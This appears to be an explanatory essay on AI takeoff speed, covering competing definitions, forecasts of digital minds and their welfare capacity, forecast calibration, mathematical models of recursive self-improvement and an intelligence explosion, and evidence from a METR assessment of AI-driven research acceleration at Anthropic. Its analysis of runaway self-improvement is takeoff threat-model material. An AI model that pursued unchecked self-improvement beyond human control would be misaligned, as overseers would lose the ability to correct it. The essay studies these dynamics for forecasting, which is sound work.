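# How the Speed of AI Takeoff Affects Long-Range Forecasts of AI and Digital Minds

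## Takeoff speed, digital minds and forecast reliability

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to far exceeding people at it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines it more loosely as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff speed is measured by the time between two stated milestones, so a fast takeoff is a short one. Estimates range from minutes to centuries, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems that help build better AI systems would cause a runaway speed-up.

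Any forecast that reaches decades ahead depends on assumptions about whether an AI takeoff will happen before the forecast date and how long it will last. This applies to predictions of the size of the economy in 2050 and of the number of computer systems that will have experiences of their own by then.

### Measuring the speed

The best-known scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his three classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff likely because he expected people to put more effort into AI once it reached human level and expected further improvement to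 get easier. The scale has gaps, since a takeoff of two weeks belongs to no class, but its starting point is a bigger problem. AI could upend the economy before reaching human level, and the scale would leave out that period.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth. As AI Impacts words his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in a little over two decades, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any global growth on record.

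Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a cruder form of a powerful technology is easier to build and usually arrives first. He argues that AI that adds perhaps 50% to output in a year should arrive years before AI that doubles it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, holds that a single project could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else, with few economic signs beforehand. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on their dispute, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

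Economic output is easy to measure, but it can be a misleading guide to takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy split into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest stays constant. Total output is up 6% after three years and 26% after four, and it has doubled after five. The first one-year doubling begins about four and a half years in, when output is only 50% above its starting level, so no four-year doubling has come before it. This economy therefore fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that gross domestic product (GDP) is overrated as a measure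 of both when powerful AI arrives and how quickly takeoff follows.

Tom Davidson shared part of that worry. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy he considered timing the years in which growth rises from 5% to 30% a year, and set the idea aside because bottlenecks could hide explosive progress in AI from the growth figures. He starts his clock instead when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI could do the same for every one of them, with each task counting in proportion to its economic value in 2020. Several words in that definition do a lot of work:

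- A *cognitive task* is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes much of what a plumber does.
- *Readily* means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- *Automate* is stronger than *perform*. There must be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone now doing the tasks.

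Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought 5% was too low, since a single success such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50% was too high, since AI would already be transforming the economy by then. Workers receive about half of a world output of some $100 trillion, so automating 20% of their work would be worth around $10 trillion a year, which is large but still imaginable.

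Davidson's takeoff period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. He chose the earlier period because he thinks the main dispute is about how quickly AI goes from very useful to human-level. He acknowledges that the share of tasks AI could automate is hard to observe, and that the list of tasks changes as the economy does. Two careful observers might disagree by years about when AI passed the 20% mark. The measured length of takeoff also depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than the economy at large, so measuring from the point when AI could do 20% of that research gives an earlier start and a longer takeoff.

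### Why a "slow" takeoff can be short

Christiano's use of "slow" has caused much confusion. Raemon, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, complained about it in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Christiano describes a smooth takeoff, one without a sudden jump. Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would on average take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because developers would use AI for AI research throughout, rather than only near the end.

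A takeoff can be short and still pass Christiano's test. If successive doublings of output take eight, four, two and one years, output grows 16-fold in 15 years. A four-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling would also pass, and would take five years in total. Davidson's model assumes that capabilities improve continuously, and its median result is about three years from the 20% mark to full automation.

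Duration and smoothness are therefore separate questions. A takeoff could be smooth and last two years, or it could last thirty years and consist of long plateaus with leaps between them. A smooth takeoff offers earlier warning signs, but if it is short, forecasters may have little time to interpret them.

### Timelines, capabilities and impact

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone arrives, and it is easy to confuse with takeoff speed because both involve dates. Two forecasters may share a timeline in which AI matches human professionals in 2035 but disagree about takeoff speed, with one expecting superintelligence the next year and the other in 2060.

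Timelines and takeoff speed are not independent, though. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson finds that if human-level AI is easy to build, takeoff also tends to be fast. The gap between 20% automation and full automation is then smaller. Developers can also cross it quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run, since that share will still be low when takeoff begins. Someone who shortens their timeline after learning that AI is easier to build than they thought therefore has some reason to expect a faster takeoff too. This tendency comes from one model, however, and an early start does not by itself rule out a gradual takeoff.

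Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI can do, from an impact takeoff, the rise in its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; firms build it into widely used products; and it begins to affect productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

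It is hard to say how far apart the stages will be. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI systems might speed up their own adoption, and they do not expect the historical gaps to be a safe guide. They also report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The distinction between stages probably explains part of this difference. Framing also explains part of it, since researchers give quite different dates when the wording of a question changes.

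Impact usually trails capability because of regulation, resistance from workers and ordinary caution, but it can also arrive suddenly. A laboratory might use its best systems only internally, to speed up its own research, then release them all at once when that advantage runs out. Outsiders who watched only economic statistics would see very little sign of these systems until the release, which is one more reason to ask whether a forecast is about takeoff in capability or in impact.

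### Digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Other studies use the term for systems with certain outward traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, so a chatbot could qualify even if it has no experiences. Observers can check for these traits, but there is no agreed test for experience, so a forecast about digital minds in the first sense might never be settled.

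Neither definition has much to do with work. An economic agent is anything that works, buys, sells or invests for itself or others, including people, firms and AI systems. A program that orders stock for a warehouse is an economic agent but very likely not a mind, while a simulated being could have a rich inner life and never earn anything. A forecast of the number of AI workers is therefore not a forecast of the number of digital minds.

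If digital minds can feel, the morally important quantity is their welfare capacity, which is how much well-being or suffering a being or population can have. The number of minds is only a rough guide to it, because a small population could have a large capacity if its members felt things far more intensely than people do. Welfare capacity also doesn't determine whether their lives are good or bad, and the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were divided on that.

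In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 respondents about both when digital minds might arrive and how quickly their collective welfare capacity might grow. The typical answer put a 20% probability on digital minds by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Many respondents expected the collective welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of billions of people within a decade of the first one. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample may contain too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important. If so, the answers are better evidence of how specialists reason than of what a broad range of experts believes.

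In an earlier essay, Saad and Caviola defined a digital minds takeoff as the transition from a time when no digital mind has any capacity for welfare to a time when digital minds together have a great deal of it. This takeoff and a takeoff in AI capabilities might happen decades apart, or one might happen without the other. They describe a digital minds takeoff along five dimensions.

*Speed* is how quickly total welfare capacity rises. The essay's example of a dividing line is whether digital minds reach the capacity of 10 billion humans within ten years of the first one. *Timing* is when the takeoff begins, with "early" meaning within ten years of the essay, by 2034. *Altitude* is how high the total goes within 50 years. A low takeoff levels off near the capacity of 10 billion humans, and a high one reaches at least 100 billion. *Progression* is whether the total climbs gradually, for example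 in step with computing power, or jumps, as it might when a government lifts a ban or developers switch to a new kind of system. *Distribution* is whether all digital minds follow much the same path. If several companies create different kinds at different times and rates, a single total will hide most of those differences.

A forecast can be right on one dimension and badly wrong on another, so a prediction of "digital minds by 2040" gives little information about altitude or distribution. As with AI, a "slow" takeoff in digital minds could still be fast. Welfare capacity growing 10% a year would look slow beside most of the essay's scenarios, yet it would double about every seven years, and Saad and Caviola doubt that people would extend moral concern to digital minds at anything like that rate.

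### What makes a forecast reliable

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether 70% was the right probability.

Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Suppose half of 100 yes-or-no questions turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated. Another answers 90% to half of the questions and 10% to the rest, and the events in each group happen exactly that often. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her answers are far more useful. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The first forecaster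 scores 0.25 and the second 0.09.

A forecaster of dates or quantities is calibrated if their 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. But a range from next year to the year 2500 is too wide to help anyone make a decision. A reliable long-range forecast needs both honest probabilities and a range narrow enough to be useful. These goals conflict because the easiest way to avoid being wrong is to widen the range.

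The calibration of takeoff forecasts is also hard to check. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have a good record on short, well-specified questions, but that this does not guarantee accuracy on vague questions about unprecedented events decades away. Nobody has a track record on human-level AI, because forecasts of it have not yet come due. It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust, since AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, skilled forecasters lack the researchers' technical knowledge, and there is no evidence on how to weigh one group against the other.

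### Horizons in years and in change

A forecast horizon, how far ahead a forecast looks, is normally measured in years, but it can also be measured by how much change is expected along the way. In a takeoff, a horizon that is short in years can contain a great deal of change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate this by compressing the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925, so that a forecaster in 1925 looking ten years ahead would have to foresee all of them. On this timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

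To convert a forecast's horizon from calendar years to old-pace years, let *s* be the speed of progress at a given moment as a multiple of the old pace. The horizon in old-pace years is the sum of *s* over the years of the forecast, or the integral of *s* if it changes continuously. Suppose progress keeps its old pace until a takeoff begins and then runs ten times faster. If the takeoff begins after two years, a ten-year forecast spans 2 + 80 = 82 old-pace years. If it begins after eight, the forecast spans 8 + 20 = 28. The difficulty of forecasting to a given calendar date may therefore vary greatly with when the takeoff begins, and forecasters cannot know how difficult their task is without first forecasting the takeoff.

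A single multiple is a simplification, because some things would speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where researchers must wait for slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Human deliberation would hardly speed up at all. They compare the result to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that a century of technological progress in under a decade is likely. By their estimate, the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people, so total research effort would surge once AI's contribution rivalled the human one. This assumes that AI's cognitive work keeps growing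 at roughly its current rate up to that point and beyond. If they are right, a ten-year forecast about software has to cover a century or more of ordinary progress, while a ten-year forecast about how a legislature works has to cover little more than ten years of ordinary change. A forecast about digital minds depends on both, since engineers would create them and legislatures would decide how people may treat them.

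## The feedback loop that could make AI progress accelerate

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for a century of progress in a decade only requires AI systems to keep adding research effort at about the rate they do now. Takeoff could be much faster if those systems also improved AI itself, because each improvement would then add to the effort behind the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call the runaway speed-up that might follow an intelligence explosion.

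The statistician I. J. Good (1966) made the classic argument for this feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than itself, which could then do the same. Good had no doubt that human intelligence would fall far behind. He also thought people needed the machine, and his paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

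Good's argument does not establish how large each improvement would be or how long each generation would take to build. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, improvements could continue forever without their total exceeding twice the first gain. Most later work on intelligence explosions tries to answer these two questions.

A loop of this kind could run through hardware or software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into AI. New chips take years to manufacture, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats software as the classic case among several possible loops. In a software-only explosion, the stock of computer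 chips stays roughly constant.

### The growth law

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how technology improves:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

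The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of progress changes when more people work at once. Researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way, so Jones's theory puts λ at 1 or less. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed research staff improves technology by the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

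If β is positive, a constant number of researchers produces a falling rate of growth. Technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers does, which is how Jones explains its past exponential growth. In that steady state, each doubling of research labour produces λ/β doublings of technology, and this ratio is the returns parameter r.

Automation changes the equation because research labour no longer depends on the number of people. Suppose AI systems do all the research and their software becomes twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of labour is the computing power available for running them, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

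dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, so does δC^λ, which can be shortened to c. Writing ε for λ − β gives the growth law

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

The percentage growth rate is (dA/dt)/A, or cA^ε, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε. If r is above 1, ε is positive and each doubling takes less time than the last. The table gives three examples, all starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress.

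| r | ε | Successive doubling times, in months | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 4.5, 5.2, 5.9, 6.8 … | Growth continues but its rate fades |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 … | Exponential growth |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 … | Infinity after 19 months |

In the last row the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into 19 months. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to behave this way. The formula must stop applying by that date, but it may describe progress well for some time beforehand.

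Growth laws of this type have misled forecasters before. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth had begun to slow by the 1970s, and the date has now passed.

Li and colleagues also tested whether randomness changes the threshold, using a model in which improvements arrive at random times and may vary in size. In that model, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible if r is 1 or below, just as in the smooth equation.

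### The case for a software-only explosion

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a software-only explosion. They ask whether r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, will be above 1 once AI has fully automated AI research. Past data bear on this question. If r has been above 1 for human researchers, then doubling efficiency would double the number of AI researchers, which should be more than enough to double efficiency again. The loop could sustain itself without more chips or people.

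Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). For three subfields of AI research, the central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one is entirely above 1. As an illustration, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the first range and found a 74% chance that r exceeds 1.

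Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. This λ is strange because duplication of effort should keep it at or below 1, while 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. One likely reason is that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from hardware. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the estimates of r too high for a period when the number of chips barely grew.

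Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on specific skills and better tools for the AI to use, and this may bias them downward. Ho and Whitfill also measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which could bias their estimates of r in either direction. The estimates make an explosion plausible, but they do not establish that r is above 1.

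Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the averages are right and nothing else gets in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months of full automation. The same formula gives an infinite rate of progress two months later, which is impossible, so it must fail by then and could fail before the tenfold speedup.

The calculation also begins at today's pace, although full automation would greatly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens, so this would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands of people in research. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress nearly 16,000 times as fast overnight. I would not believe any such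 number, and Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need to test their ideas, and tests use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses five inputs that could hold the loop back: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI systems. How much a scarce input slows the loop depends largely on whether a plentiful one can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is well above 1, enough thinking can replace most experiments. When σ is 0, thinking and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxi drivers and taxis.

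Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for research at leading AI companies using two models, which gave opposite results. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. Their other model accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest AI systems. In that model, σ is about 0, so extra labour achieves little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on computing budgets and wages, and they call their work a first estimate.

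The main question is whether small experiments are a good guide to what works at full size. If they are, a company can run more of them as its software improves. Otherwise, its experiments have to grow along with its main training runs, and better algorithms don't solve that problem because they make both more efficient in the same proportion. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs to much larger ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open.

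A shortage of computing power could also cap the speed-up without preventing it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example where σ is about 0.83, which means labour and experiments are moderately poor substitutes. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This cap is hardly reassuring for forecasting, because a 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days.

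Much weaker returns are also possible. According to an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's piece, posted with it on an online forum, effective returns fall roughly threefold, to below 1, if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output. I treat the exact figure with caution because it comes from an automated summary, but a third of 1.39 is 0.46, and progress would fade at that level. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much their output differs.

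Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have got round this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers pass a check. This method suits AI research because an AI can often measure whether a change to its code helped. It suits biology less because the checks are slow and expensive.

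### Rounds of improvement take time

The growth law treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A company must design, train and deploy a system before that system can help with the next one, and training runs alone can take three months or more. Ord's paper examines the mathematics of improvement in rounds, which considerably weakens the case for singular growth.

He begins by asking whether superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, must end in a singularity. In the growth law above, it must. But that law assumes that dA/dt is a power of A, and Ord considers any law of the form dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

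t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, growth is singular. The integral is finite for A^(1+ε) with any positive ε, but infinite for A log A. With A log A, the growth rate is proportional to log A, so it rises without limit, yet A is finite at every date.

Growth under A log A is doubly exponential, meaning the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A quantity that rises from 10 to 100 in some period will reach 10,000 after another such period and 100 million after a third. Ord suggests this could happen if each AI researcher contributed in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. He considers it a narrow possibility, since a small amount of duplicated work or a slight increase in the difficulty of ideas would change the growth pattern.

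Generation time, Ord's term for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, makes that possibility much wider. If every round lasts a year, only finitely many rounds have happened by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so A cannot be infinite, however large the improvements are. Even if every round squared the level of software, growth would be doubly exponential but not singular.

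A singularity is possible only if the rounds of the feedback loop get shorter. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI systems do all the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling also doubles the speed at which they work. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

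Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Growth is singular if and only if

- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If the improvements add up to a finite number, A never passes some fixed level. But if the lengths have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite one, infinitely many rounds take place in a finite time and carry A past every level.

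A small difference in how quickly rounds shorten can matter more than an enormous difference in how much each round improves A. If round n lasts 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity arrives at the end of that time even if round n adds only 1/n to A.

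Ord thinks the time per round of improvement is very unlikely to shrink towards zero in practice. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and developing a better training method for a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but doing this without changing the model would probably stop helping quite soon.

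If rounds have a minimum length and each improves AI by a similar percentage, Ord expects an explosion to have three phases. The growth rate would first rise as automation shortens the rounds, then hold constant at a much higher level, and finally fall as AI approaches some limit. Growth would be superexponential only in the first phase.

Li and colleagues reached a matching result with a different model. They assume that improvements take a fixed time D to deploy, so the research workforce depends on the level of software D months ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current level:

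dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t−D))^λ

Here k converts the level of software into an amount of labour. During any period of length D, the workforce is already fixed by what happened in the previous period, so A can rise only by a finite amount. Because this is true of every period, a singularity cannot occur at any date, however short the fixed delay and whatever the value of r.

Growth in this model can still be extremely fast. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r every D months. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved 1,000-fold since the start would then reach a million-fold improvement about six months later and a trillion-fold improvement about six months after that. Li and colleagues present such numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Their result also assumes that every improvement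 passes through the delay, so it does not cover a system that can also improve itself instantly.

According to Ord, Eth and Davidson suggest that AI might speed up retraining a little in each round, so that the rounds keep getting shorter. They do not suggest that this could continue forever. A retraining delay that shrinks for several years and then stops shrinking would rule out a singularity but still allow a very short takeoff.

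This makes an explosion hard to recognise from early data. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the simple law, this rising growth rate would imply a singularity, but if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would be none. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens at every level of A, including levels nobody has reached. A takeoff could also be disruptive without a rising growth rate, since a constant tenfold speed-up would be enough.

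### Physical limits and human choices

Software cannot become more efficient forever, so r must eventually fall below 1, but it is unclear how far away the limit is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress after full automation and assumes that efficiency can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion.

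Even the low end of that range allows a large acceleration. With ε at 0.39, a tenfold speed-up needs an improvement of less than 400-fold. After a millionfold improvement in software, progress would be about 200 times as fast as at the start, and efficiency would double every 15 hours. To keep up that pace, a company that needed three months for each round would have to achieve over a hundred doublings per round, while the entire millionfold improvement is only 20 doublings. On these numbers, the time needed for each round would constrain progress well before the physical limit did.

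An intelligence explosion could stop below the highest possible level of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and gaps in the available training data. Explosions that begin with different kinds of AI could therefore stop at quite different levels. Forecasters who expect any explosion to end in near-perfect reasoning are assuming that none of these lower ceilings will stop it.

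People could also weaken the loop by diverting AI labour to other things, such as safety work. In Li and colleagues' model, diverting a constant share only postpones the explosion. Diverting half would make it arrive about 2.6 times as late. Diverting a share that grows with capability can prevent it. With r at 1.39, the threshold is 47% when software is ten times better than at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times better. Competing companies would have strong reasons to divert less.

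### More efficient is not the same as more intelligent

In the growth law, A is the efficiency of AI that can already do research as well as people. Raising A lets a company run more of these AI researchers for the same money but does not make them more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two.

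Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers an earlier stage, when people still do part of the research, and finds that efficiency alone is not enough. The standard equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

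Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total output. At the σ of 0.61 he uses, with half of the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output to only about 6 times what people achieve alone. With 90% automated, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the effective workforce does not grow. A software-only explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

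Tadepalli estimates separate versions of r for efficiency and capability. For efficiency it is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability it is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate uses data on the length of tasks AI can complete, collected by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

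Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would improve forecasts more than anything else. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for knowing everything else in his model. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and if either is serious, his 49% estimate is too high.

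Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows quite what A should measure. Inference efficiency, the amount of computing power needed to run an AI system of a given ability, corresponds most directly to the number of AI researchers. But the existing estimates of r use training efficiency, the amount needed to create such a system. Better training efficiency lets a company build a more capable system, and Chan and colleagues admit that treating this as a proportional increase in the number of researchers is questionable. If researchers' talent matters more than their number, as Tadepalli's example suggests, the true effect could be larger.

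Measuring intelligence directly is also difficult because it has no natural scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings on the standard Elo scale have risen roughly linearly. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Whether AI progress counts as superexponential can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Switching between a scale and its logarithm does not change whether progress is singular, however, because a quantity becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does.

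Some measures could become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. METR, for example, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. An AI that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite score. Ord points out that this AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

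## Evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating

A runaway loop needs AI that can do research largely by itself, and no company had announced such a system by late 2026. Researchers could still measure whether progress had already sped up and estimate how much of any speedup came from AI. Figures from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI differed considerably.

### A doubling at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks working with the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and records of algorithmic efficiency, and conducted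 about 15 interviews.

The main measure of acceleration was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built to combine scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to results reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is less certain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

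METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra pace, AI use explains about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

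AI mostly assisted human researchers. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

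The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the comparison period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to an ordinary pace would look like acceleration. For instance, if the earlier rate was a fifth below normal, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals.

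The case for acceleration also depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in its technical report on Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased systems. Mowshowitz grants that, on public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept their old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They do make it harder to defend, but much of the argument then depends on a few recent, private data points.

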